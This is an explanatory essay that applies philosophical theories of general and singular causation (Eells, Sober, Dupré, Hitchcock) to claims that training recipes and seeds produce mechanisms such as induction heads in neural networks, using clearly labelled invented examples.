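# General and singular causal claims about how training produces mechanisms in neural networks

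## Recipes, runs and two kinds of causal claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a training procedure, which changes these numbers step by step until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. People then have to work out how the trained network does the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, have found working parts that nobody designed, and they tend to ask where these parts came from. The usual answer is a causal claim about training. It may be about what a way of training tends to produce or about what happened in one particular network, and the same sentence can often be read either way.

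### From recipe to network

A *training recipe* is everything a developer specifies about training except the random seed: the architecture (which parts the network has and how they connect), the data, the objective that scores the network's output, the optimizer that turns errors into parameter changes, and the schedule. The *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes these choices as drawing the network's starting parameters and shuffling the training examples before dividing them into batches. It uses a separate seed for each to measure their effects separately. From here on, one seed covers both.

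A *run* is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one network. During the run, developers usually save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, so that researchers can later inspect the network as it was partway through training.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a real case. They took the smaller members of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained nine new networks at each size to add to the one that already existed. Since architecture is part of the recipe, that makes five recipes with ten runs each. Every run lasted 143,000 optimization steps and left 154 checkpoints. Within a size, only the seed differed.

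The ten networks of a given size were alike in many ways, and training went through much the same phases whatever the seed. But on two sets of science questions, their answers settled at only moderate agreement with those of seed 0, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their prediction error and finished as outliers in accuracy. Someone who had trained only seed 3 could not have known that it was unusual.

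Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, treat an architecture and an optimization procedure as inducing a probability distribution over networks, from which each seed yields one draw. Using five of the seeds at each model size, they measured how much the networks' predictions differed at successive checkpoints. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000, the predictions grew less alike, even though each network steadily improved at predicting text. The larger networks slowly converged again, while the smallest never really did. A causal claim can therefore be about the distribution of networks that a training recipe induces or about the particular network that one run produces.

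### A mechanism that many networks share

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" for the organization of a network's internal activity, and of the operations on that activity, that together produce some behavior. The best-known example is the induction head, which *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) still treats as the canonical circuit in language models. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. It relies on a second head, in an earlier layer, that marks each position with the token just before it.

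Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this description into a test. They feed the network a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and makes the network more likely to output that token (copying). Memorized word statistics don't help with random tokens, so a head that passes is applying a rule.

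"Induction head" in this sense names a *type* of mechanism, and a particular head in a particular layer of one network is an *instance* of that type. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect two networks from the same recipe to have the same function in the same slot. Trott lists several respects in which mechanisms in two networks might correspond, including function, position and time of appearance, and treats shared function as the minimum. Mechanisms can correspond in one respect but not another. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, and found that they appeared at about the same point in training in nearly all cases, around step 1,000, while their position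 varied a good deal more.

Presence can also be a matter of degree. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes an architecture with a dedicated component for copying tokens from the context. In one test, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Whether the new recipe prevented the mechanism depends on how M is defined. Both recipes produced M if it means "at least one induction head", but only the ordinary one did if it means "at least ten". Anyone making a causal claim about M has to fix such a criterion first, preferably before counting the heads.

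### The general claim and the singular claim

Philosophers have long distinguished general causal claims from singular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* contrasts the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" with the singular claim that Jill's heavy smoking caused her to develop lung cancer. Claims about training divide in the same way. Let R be the recipe a developer used and R′ some alternative.

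| | Medicine | Training |
|---|---|---|
| General claim | Smoking causes lung cancer. | Recipe R, rather than R′, tends to produce induction heads. |
| Singular claim | Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer. | Recipe R, rather than R′, produced the induction heads in the network from seed 17. |

The general claim is also called type-level, and the singular claim token-level. ("Token" here means an individual case, not a unit of text.) The philosopher Ellery Eells used both terms in a 1991 book. Its chapter *Token-level probabilistic causation* treats token causation as a relation between two concrete events that actually occurred, and type-level causation as a relation between properties.

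The plainest difference is that a singular causal claim implies that the cause and effect occurred, while a general claim does not. "Cause" is a success verb in a singular claim, so if Jill's smoking caused her cancer, then Jill smoked and had cancer. Elliott Sober, in the first half of Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (1986), observes that smoking could be a positive causal factor for heart attacks even if no one smoked and no one had a heart attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) repeats Eells's example that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one.

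Likewise, the claim that recipe R tends to produce induction heads can be true before anyone has run R, and a developer planning a large run needs claims of this sort. The singular claim about seed 17, by contrast, is false if the developer trained seed 17 under another recipe or if its network has no induction heads, whatever happened in the other seeds.

Even if both things occurred, the singular claim may be false. In Sober's example, Harry smoked and then had a heart attack. Smoking raised his risk, but something else may have caused the attack. Likewise, R may favor M in general, and the network from seed 17 may have come from R and contain M, even though none of the features that distinguish R from R′ caused M in that network. A singular claim can also be true when the corresponding general claim is false. *The Metaphysics of Causation* includes a case from the philosopher Michael Scriven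 in which someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, although reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause stained carpets.

Philosophers dispute how the two kinds of causation are related. Some take general claims to be generalizations over singular ones, others derive the singular from the general, and Eells held that neither is more fundamental. In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock finds it unpalatable to treat them as independent, since whether one event caused another surely has a great deal to do with whether events of the first type tend to cause events of the second. This seems right, and a general claim is probably some evidence for a singular one. But it doesn't establish the singular claim, and how strongly it supports that claim needs to be argued.

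Both training claims in the table include the words "rather than R′". Hitchcock wants such a clause because causal claims are true or false relative to a specific alternative. Suppose Susan steals a bicycle and is arrested. Stealing the bicycle caused the arrest if the alternative is buying it, but not if the alternative is stealing something else. Training claims are ambiguous in the same way. Pythia's developers trained one set of models on a large text collection called the Pile and another on a copy with the duplicates removed. "Training on the Pile produced this mechanism" might mean training on the Pile rather than the deduplicated copy, in which case repeated text is the suspected cause. It might also mean training on the Pile rather than not training at all, which makes the claim close to trivial. The intended alternative is the claim's *contrast recipe*. A claim without one is hard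 to test because it is hard to say what would count against it.

### What a mechanism does is a separate question

Interpretability researchers also often claim that a mechanism produces some behavior of the network, which is a causal claim about neither recipes nor seeds. For instance, Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. One of their methods is ablation, in which they disable a head in a trained network and measure what the network can no longer do. They carried out more than 50,000 ablations across 34 models, and in small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

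This is good evidence about how those networks work, but no evidence about why they came to work that way. Barez and colleagues similarly note that an ablation in the final model shows that the head is necessary for the behavior at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. To study formation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop.

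Even there, the conclusion Barez and colleagues have in mind is that the mechanism causes the capability, whereas in a claim about where M came from, M is the effect. The altered architecture also bears on that second claim, because it is a change of recipe and it changed whether and when the circuit formed. One experiment can bear on both questions here, but only because someone intervened on training, since ablation in the finished network can't test where the circuit came from.

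A mechanism's function and origin can vary separately. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a conventionally trained model of 3 billion parameters with one that began with four layers and grew deeper by duplicating them. Both ended up with heads that score highly on prefix matching. In the grown model, though, the twelve strongest heads trace back to four heads in the original four-layer network, so most of them are copies that were trained further. A researcher who looked only at what the heads do would miss this. Some mechanisms may also have a history but no current function. Naomi Saphra, in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, compares them to the human tailbone and urges researchers to examine earlier checkpoints as well as the last one. Saphra adds that observing training is not always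 enough either, because causal claims require interventions.

### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers illustrates these distinctions. A team trains 100 seeds twice each, once under recipe R and once under the contrast recipe R′. The team classifies each network as containing mechanism M or not, using a test it fixed in advance. In this example, repeating a seed under the same recipe gives the same result.

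| | M under R′ | No M under R′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M under R** | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| **No M under R** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Each seed falls in exactly one of the four inner cells. M appears under both recipes for 35 seeds, under R only for another 35, under R′ only for 5, and under neither for 25. R therefore produces M in 70 of its 100 runs, and R′ does so in 40 of its 100.

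This design is a *paired-seed experiment*. Researchers do run such experiments, though seldom with 100 seeds. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), for example, each seed supplies one set of starting parameters, which three networks share. The networks also receive the training examples in the same order. Only their labels differ: correct for one network, shuffled once for another, and reshuffled at every pass through the data for the third.

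Most research on training provides much less data than the full table. One team may report the 70 and the 40 from separate batches of seeds, without knowing how each seed would have turned out under the other recipe. Another may follow a single network from the top row through its checkpoints, or look for the training examples that shaped it. A laboratory may have trained a very large model only once, under R, with no second seed and no run under R′ for comparison. All of them may write that the recipe produced the mechanism. Which of the two claims does each study support?

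## What "this recipe tends to produce the mechanism" means

A general claim has to be clear before anyone can test it, and "tends to" is ambiguous. Someone who writes that recipe R tends to produce mechanism M may mean that M is common among the networks that R yields. Or the writer may mean that R makes M more likely than the contrast recipe R′ does. If P(M | R) is the probability that a run of R ends in a network containing M, the frequency reading is that P(M | R) is high, and the comparative reading is that

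P(M | R) > P(M | R′).

Either can hold without the other, as some more invented numbers show.

| Mechanism | Runs with it under R | Runs with it under R′ | Frequent under R? | Does R raise its probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern nearly every network learns | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | Yes | No |
| A rare circuit | 4 of 100 | 1 of 100 | No | Yes |
| M in the 100-seed example | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Yes | Yes |

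Only the comparative reading is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with salt that a sorcerer has hexed. The hexed salt always dissolves in water, but the hex doesn't cause this, because ordinary salt always dissolves too. Similarly, if a researcher trains 100 networks under R and finds the same pattern in 95 of them, the pattern might be just as common in networks trained without R. Runs of R alone can't rule this out, however many there are.

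R quadruples the rare circuit's probability, by contrast, but the circuit is still unlikely to appear in the next network. Whether that makes R a strong cause depends on the measure. In his half of a paper with Papineau, Sober prefers the difference between the two probabilities to their ratio, since a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 is surely more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. By that measure, R is a much stronger cause of M in the 100-seed example (0.30) than of the rare circuit (0.03).

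### Why "without R" is not a contrast

Probabilistic theories of causation usually compare a cause C with its absence, so that C raises the probability of an effect E if P(E | C) > P(E | not-C). For a training recipe R, "not-R" covers every other architecture, dataset and schedule anyone might have used. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, uses a drug trial to show the problem with grouping different alternatives together. Patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the patients not on the moderate dose are split equally between placebo and strong dose, their average recovery rate is 0.55, so the moderate dose looks harmful. It looks helpful only if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. But the effect of a moderate dose on a sick person can't depend on how many other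 people got placebos.

The remedy is to compare the recipe with a specific alternative, as with Susan's bicycle. The moderate dose promotes recovery compared with the placebo but hinders it compared with the strong dose. The comparative reading therefore replaces P(M | not-R) in the textbook formula with P(M | R′), where R′ is the alternative recipe.

Hitchcock doubts that any neutral baseline can serve as the contrast for every causal claim. A blood pressure of 180/120 is dangerous compared with a normal one, but it improves survival compared with a blood pressure of zero. An untrained network is a similarly unhelpful contrast, because almost any recipe that can produce the mechanism will seem to promote it when compared with no training.

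A causal claim that names a contrast can still be vague if its cause is a mixture. If a drug's two doses have opposite effects, the effect of "taking the drug" depends on the mix of doses. "Training with repeated text" is vague in the same way, because a little repetition may act differently from a lot. For a quantity like this, Hitchcock recommends giving the whole function, which here would be the probability of M at each level of repetition. A claim that M is more likely at one level than at another then states one fact about that function.

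### Eells's theory, built up

Raising a probability is still not enough for causation. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm follows. Falling mercury therefore raises the probability of a storm without causing it, because the pressure is a common cause of both. Once the pressure is known, the barometer adds nothing:

P(storm | falling mercury & low pressure) = P(storm | low pressure).

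In the standard terminology, the pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm. In early theories of causation, Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes therefore counted C as a cause of a later event E only if C raised E's probability and nothing earlier than C screened C off from E.

That condition deals with correlations that aren't causal, but a common cause can also hide or reverse a real effect. Suppose a researcher downloads 200 finished networks, half made with R and half with R′. Developers used R mostly for small models, and large models are more likely to contain M whichever recipe is used.

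| | M under R | M under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Large models | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All models | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

R does better among both small and large models but worse overall, which is a case of Simpson's paradox. In the usual philosophical example, smokers live in the countryside, where the air is clean, and so get less lung cancer than non-smokers in the city, even though smoking harms people in both places.

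In response, Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms proposed making the comparison separately within each *background context*, meaning a full setting of the other factors relevant to the effect. Here, the context fixes everything else causally relevant to M, except what R itself influences. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, a comparison among people with equally tarred lungs would show no effect of smoking. Likewise, if R favors induction heads by making the earlier head they rely on form more often, a comparison restricted to networks that already have the earlier head would miss R's contribution.

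Anyone applying this rule must already know something about what causes M. Eells accepts that, and doesn't claim to reduce causation to probability. With R′ in place of "not-C", Eells's classification runs as follows:

- R is a *positive* cause of M if P(M | R & B) > P(M | R′ & B) in every background context B.
- R is a *negative* cause of M if P(M | R & B) < P(M | R′ & B) in every B.
- R is *neutral* for M if the two probabilities are equal in every B.
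- R is a *mixed* cause of M in all remaining cases.

A mixed cause may raise the probability of its effect in some contexts and lower it in others. *Probabilistic Causal Interaction* (Eells 1986) suggests that an interaction with a third factor may explain such a reversal. But a cause is also mixed if it raises the probability in some contexts and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Skyrms was more lenient, and required only that a cause raise the probability in at least one context and never lower it.

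Finally, the claim is relative to a population. In *Populations and probability* (1991), a chapter of the book on the two levels of causation, Eells argues that type-level causation is a relation among a cause factor, an effect factor, a particular population, and the kind of population it is. Hitchcock suggests picturing the kind as a chance set-up that repeatedly generates populations, including the actual one. The probability of M is then the frequency M would approach if the set-up kept running. In the 100-seed example, the population is those 100 seeds, and its kind might be "seeds from this random-number generator, for models of this size". Strictly, 70 of 100 is an estimate of P(M | R), and another 100 seeds might give 66 or 73, but the discussion below treats 0.70 and 0.40 as exact.

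### Seeds as contexts or as chance

Read literally, Eells's rule puts the seed in the background context, because the seed makes a difference to whether M appears and the choice of recipe doesn't influence the seed. Each of the 100 seeds is then a separate context. Since repeating a seed under the same recipe gives the same result, every probability within a context is 0 or 1. R raises the probability of M from 0 to 1 in 35 contexts, lowers it from 1 to 0 in 5, and leaves it unchanged in 60 (35 with M either way and 25 without). R is therefore a mixed cause of M.

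The alternative is to treat the seed as the source of chance. Everything else that matters to M, such as model size, is the same in all 200 runs, so there is only one context. R raises M's probability from 0.40 to 0.70 in that context, so it is a positive cause.

The average effect is the same size either way, since 35 seeds gained and 5 lost make a net gain of 30 in 100. The first difference is how hard it is for a recipe to be a positive cause. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, R raises M's probability in *every* context only if R produces M in all 100 seeds and R′ produces it in none. A single seed that yields M under both recipes makes the claim false. Almost every recipe would then be a mixed cause of almost every mechanism it affects, and the classification would no longer be much use to developers.

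The choice also changes what evidence the claim needs. If we treat seeds as chance, it is enough to estimate the two rates, 0.70 and 0.40, from separate batches of runs. If we treat them as contexts, we need a paired-seed experiment, because the same two rates are compatible with R removing M from no seeds or from as many as 30.

Sober's version of the theory rules out seeds as contexts because it assumes that the probabilities linking causes to effects lie strictly between 0 and 1. Eells is less restrictive, and the *Introduction* (1991) to Eells's book describes applications of the theory, including scientific explanation and rational decision, that hold whether or not determinism is assumed.

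*A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation* (Twardy and Korb, 2004) distinguishes two ways a group can be homogeneous for an effect. The group is *objectively* homogeneous if no property computable beforehand makes a difference to the effect's probability within the group, and *epistemically* homogeneous if nobody knows of such a property. The 100 seeds are not objectively homogeneous, because one could in principle compute what each seed will do, if only by running it. But they are epistemically homogeneous as long as nobody can tell a promising seed from an unpromising one without training it.

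For a general claim, treating seeds as chance seems the better choice. A developer about to start a run with a fresh seed wants to know that the probability of M is 0.70 rather than 0.40, and has no use for a list of what happened to seeds 1 to 100. If someone found a measurable feature of the starting parameters that predicts whether R will help, that feature should be added to the background context, and the remaining variation among seeds could still count as chance. A claim about seed 17 in particular depends instead on that seed's cell in the table.

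### Must a cause work in every context?

Treating seeds as chance removes one source of mixed causes, but model size and other factors remain. *Contextual unanimity* is the requirement that a positive cause raise the probability of its effect in every context. John Dupré attacked this requirement in 1984, and Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, restates the counterexample. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average, but a small minority of people have a constitution (a rare gene, in the usual telling) that makes smoking protective. Under unanimity, "smoking causes lung cancer" is then false. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, unanimity also implies that nobody has good reason to believe the claim even now, and that the tobacco industry's apologists were right.

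Dupré's proposal is that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a *fair sample*, one that represents the mix of background contexts in the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* gives the condition as a formula. Written for recipes, it is

Σ P(M | R & B) × P(B) > Σ P(M | R′ & B) × P(B),

where each sum runs over all the background contexts B. Both sides use the same weights P(B), and this is what defeats Simpson's paradox. In the 200 downloaded networks, the raw rate for R came mostly from small models and the rate for R′ mostly from large ones. Half of all the networks were small, so with equal weights R scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60, against 0.50 for R′. The reversal is gone.

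In *Probabilistic Causality*, his 1987 reply to Dupré, Eells defended unanimity. By Dupré's account, the defense rests on the relativity of causal claims to populations. Smoking is a positive cause among people without the protective constitution, a negative cause among people with it, and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. This is more informative than "smoking causes cancer", and it doesn't help the tobacco industry. Eells also objected to fair samples. Suppose smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who don't. Whether smoking causes heart attacks in the whole population would then depend on how many people exercise, which Eells thought was unacceptable. He concluded that average effect is "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

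Dupré accepts the consequence and doesn't find it troubling. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected everyone's heart, and Dupré sees no reason why exercise habits should matter less than biochemistry. Dupré also argues that unanimity is impossible to check in practice. With n relevant yes-or-no factors there are 2ⁿ possible contexts, and at 31 factors there are about as many contexts as people. The same problem arises in training, since a 32-bit seed alone can take more than four billion values.

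Twardy and Korb criticize unanimity as too lax. It requires only that an effect have the same direction in every group, so a treatment that improves survival by 300% in one group and 5% in another counts as unanimous. They would make causal claims relative to homogeneous contexts, so that the effect has a definite strength as well as a direction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupré and Eells disagree about very little beyond the use of the word "cause". They agree about which factors are causally relevant, and they would fill in the same table of probabilities. Eells's book even includes the difference between the two sums in Dupré's formula, under the name "average degree of causal significance". In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) makes a similar argument about causation generally, that there are several relations worth studying and that the search for *the*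 causal relation is a mistake.

Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), agrees that the debate no longer looks substantive, but thinks Eells conflated two problems: confounding, where a common cause distorts the comparison, and variation, where the effect truly differs between contexts. Eells defended unanimity partly as a protection against spurious correlations, but removing confounding doesn't require the effect to be the same everywhere. This seems right, and it matters for training studies because a reversal between small and large models doesn't indicate a flawed experiment. The recipes' effects may really differ with model size.

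### What a randomized comparison measures

Dupré's strongest argument is based on the controlled experiment. A proper test of whether smoking causes cancer would take a large random sample of infants and force half of them to smoke for life. This would be unethical, but anyone with enough computing power can ethically run a similar experiment on networks. If a developer assigns recipes to runs at random, the background contexts should be distributed alike in both groups, apart from chance differences. The difference between the groups then estimates the difference between the two sums in Dupré's formula.

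A randomized comparison of recipes measures the effect described by the comparative reading, averaged over the population that the runs came from. In Weinberger's example, exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for the quarter of people with a family history and by 0.1 for everyone else. A trial will measure an average reduction of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125, even if nobody recorded family histories.

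A trial like this can't show that R is a positive cause in Eells's sense, because it measures R's average effect across contexts, not its effect in each one. If the average effect is positive, R must raise M's probability in at least one context. If the average is zero, R may make no difference in any context, or it may raise M's probability in some contexts and lower it in others by amounts that cancel out.

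### Which runs the claim is about

If the answer is an average over a population, the claim should specify the population. For a claim about two complete recipes, only the seed is left to vary, so the population consists of seeds. The random-number generator determines how much weight each seed gets in the average, and 100 fresh seeds are a fair sample by Dupré's standard.

Most researchers want to make a broader claim. They are interested in one part of a recipe, such as whether the training text contains duplicates, and want the result to hold for more than one model size. The other parts of the recipe can then vary, so the population may include training runs with different text samples, model sizes and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters).

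Samples of text, like seeds, can be drawn at random from a larger collection, so an average over them has natural weights. Experimenters choose the model sizes and learning rates, so an average over those depends on their choices. Suppose that removing duplicates raises M's probability from 0.40 to 0.70 in small models and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.70 in large ones. A study with equally many runs of each size finds an average gain of 0.10, while a study with four large models for every small one finds an average loss of 0.02. Both averages are correct, and their signs differ only because the studies used different mixes of model sizes.

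Eells's complaint about averages is a strong one here. It makes sense to follow Dupré in averaging over what varies by chance, such as seeds, and Eells in reporting results separately for each setting a developer picks, such as model size. "Removing duplicates promotes M in small models and inhibits it in large ones" is more useful than either average. But it applies only to the sizes tested, because, as Dupré says, controlled experiments give reliable evidence only about the population from which the samples came.

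Separate reporting can also be abused. Weinberger points out that Eells's freedom to subdivide populations works like an adjustable parameter, because one can keep dividing until the cause is unanimous in each part. In the 100-seed example, R is a unanimous positive cause of M among the 35 seeds where it made the difference. But a developer can identify those seeds only by running both recipes, so the claim doesn't help predict R's effect on the next seed. A general claim should be about a population that a developer can recognize before training starts.

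## Following the probability of a mechanism through one run

An average over many runs doesn't show what happened in any one of them. Eells therefore gave singular causation a separate theory, which follows the probability of the effect through a single case as events unfold. *Token-level probabilistic causation* analyzes statements of the form "x's being of type X caused y's being of type Y", where x and y are events at definite times and places. In a training run, x might be the introduction of a new kind of data at step 50,000, and y the later formation of mechanism M.

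The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes two differences between Eells's singular and general theories of causation. The singular theory needs only the background context of the actual case, while the general theory covers every background context in a population. In the singular theory, Eells also compares the effect's probability shortly before the cause with its probability shortly after, rather than with and without the cause, and then follows it until the effect occurs. The course of this probability over time is the effect's *probability trajectory*.

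### The golf ball and the four verdicts

The standard example comes from Deborah Rosen. Peressini (2017), in *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind*, gives Eells's version with numbers. A badly putted golf ball is rolling roughly toward the cup, with a 0.25 chance of going in, when a squirrel bumps it. Balls bumped by squirrels have only about a 0.05 chance of going in, but this bump happens to send the ball straight at the cup. Just afterwards its chance is 0.8, and it goes in.

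Squirrel bumps generally keep balls out of cups, but this one put the ball in. Eells concludes that the ball went in *because of* the bump, since the probability of its going in was higher just after the bump than just before and stayed high until the ball dropped. The general tendency of squirrel bumps to keep balls out appears in the probability trajectory only as a dip at the instant of contact.

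In his half of the paper with Papineau, Sober compares the kicked golf ball with a plant that survives being sprayed with weedkiller to show that two cases can have the same probabilistic structure but differ in what caused what. The spray lowered the plant's chance of survival, just as squirrel bumps lower a ball's chance of going in, but nobody would say that the plant survived because of the spray. A trajectory can distinguish the two cases because it includes what happened between the bump or spray and the outcome. The ball's chance of going in rose sharply after the bump, while the plant's chance of survival fell after the spray and recovered slowly.

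Eells distinguishes four relations in all. An effect occurs

- *because of* an earlier event if its probability is higher shortly after the event than shortly before, and stays higher until the effect occurs;
- *despite* the event if its probability is lower shortly after, and only gradually rises from there;
- *independently of* the event if its probability is the same shortly after, and only gradually rises from there;
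- *autonomously of* the event if its probability is higher shortly after, but at some point before the effect falls back to its earlier level or below.

Peressini's wording of the first condition is stricter, since the new probability must be high as well as higher than before. The difference matters for rare mechanisms. If a data stage raises M's probability from 0.01 to 0.04 and M then forms, then under the encyclopedia's wording M formed because of the stage, but under Peressini's it did not.

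Each relation also comes in degrees, which depend on three values of the effect's probability: p₁ just before the event, p₂ just after it, and p₃, the lowest value between the event and the effect. The degree of "because of" is p₃ − p₁, that of "despite" is p₁ − p₂, that of "independently of" is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, and that of "autonomously of" is p₂ − p₃. If the lowest probability while the ball is on its way to the cup is 0.8, the ball went in because of the squirrel to degree 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

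At time t, the probability of the effect Y given two sets of facts is P(Y | K & Wₜ). K contains the other actual causes of Y that don't depend on the event under study, along with any factors that interact with that event. Wₜ contains the remaining relevant factors that are present by t. The probability changes over time because Wₜ grows while K stays the same.

### A new data stage, with invented numbers

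Suppose that four training runs each switch to a new data mixture at step 50,000, and that M forms in all four some thousands of steps later. In each run, M had a probability of 0.40 just before the switch. (This is a probability within one run at one step, unrelated to the 40 runs in the 100-seed table.)

| Shortly after the switch | Until M forms | M formed ... the new data | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
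| 0.85 | Never below 0.85 | because of | 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 |
| 0.15 | Slow rise | despite | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| 0.40 | Slow rise | independently of | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0.85 | Falls to 0.30, then rises | autonomously of | 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 |

Degrees can be compared only within the same verdict, so the 0.55 in the last row doesn't mean that the connection there is stronger than the one in the first row.

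A researcher who looked only at the finished networks would find M in all of them and might credit the new data every time. Eells credits the data only in the first run. The last run is the least intuitive, because the new data raised M's probability, the gain then disappeared, and M formed anyway from a lower probability than before the switch. An early measurement would have suggested that the data was responsible, so the probability has to be tracked until M forms.

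### Estimating the trajectory by branching

Researchers can directly estimate the probability that a training run will produce M by *branching*, which means restarting training several times from one saved checkpoint with fresh randomness. For each branch, the researcher loads the parameters and the optimizer's internal state, draws a new order for the remaining data, trains to the planned end, and tests for M. If 17 of 20 branches end with M, the estimated probability at that step is 0.85. Repeating this at later checkpoints shows how the probability changes over the rest of the run.

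This procedure gives meaning to probabilities between 0 and 1, even though each run is deterministic given its seed. The checkpoint already contains the effects of the random numbers used so far, and only the later ones count as chance. The result differs slightly from Eells's probability because K is supposed to include independent causes of M that come after the event under study, and the later order of the data may be one of them. But if the researcher held that order fixed too, every branch would repeat the same run, and the probability would always be 0 or 1.

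The value before the switch depends on which data the "before" branches train on. Developers usually schedule a data stage in advance, whereas a squirrel arrives unannounced. If branches from step 49,999 follow the schedule, they will meet the new data one step later and end with M about as often as branches from step 50,000. The trajectory would then show no jump, however much the new data mattered. To get the 0.40, the researcher has to let the "before" branches continue with the *old* data. This again requires a contrast recipe, one that matches the actual recipe up to step 50,000 and differs afterwards. Both sets of branches can start from the same checkpoint.

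Once the new stage is under way and every branch follows the schedule, the probability of M changes only by chance. If it is 0.85 at one step, its average over all branches 1,000 steps later must also be 0.85. If it falls to 0.30 in one run, that run drew unfavorable batches.

### How many branches an estimate needs

Two papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, although both used complete runs rather than branches. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) repeats each setting with 20 seeds to estimate the probability that a language model's training becomes unstable. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) also uses 20 runs, all with one fixed configuration, and finds that nine of the networks represent a certain statistic of their input well enough to pass a preset threshold. The final count excluded the first few runs because they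 had suggested a split, a sensible precaution for branches as well.

Nine out of 20 is a rough estimate, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions) of about 0.23 to 0.68. None of the 20 runs on clean text in the instability study diverged, but even that result is compatible with a true probability of divergence as high as 0.17.

The number of branches needed depends on which verdicts have to be told apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the textbook approximation is

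n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

branches at each checkpoint, where p and q are the two probabilities. Distinguishing 0.40 from 0.85 takes about 15 branches, and 0.40 from 0.15 takes nearly 50. Distinguishing 0.40 from 0.30 takes about 350. That last comparison decides whether the fourth run's probability really fell below its starting level or whether the new data deserves a little credit after all. Twenty branches can therefore support a verdict of "because of" when the effect is large, but not the finer verdicts.

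Each branch also has to run to the end. Fifty branches from the midpoint of a run take as much computing as 25 complete runs, so for now the method suits small models.

### Experiments that branch

Researchers already branch training runs, though mostly to find out when a run's outcome becomes settled. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to step k, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then blended the two sets of final parameters in varying proportions. If no blend had a noticeably higher error than the originals, the copies had ended up in the same region, and the outcome counted as settled by step k. The outcome was settled after 3% of training for a small network, ResNet-20, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.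 The results barely changed when they gave the copies of two networks a full-length training schedule whatever the value of k, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because later copies have less time to drift apart.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the fresh randomness by training two copies of a network on identical batches, after slightly altering the parameters of one copy. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions. After only 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large changes had any. On some language tasks, though, models with longer pretraining were more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task).

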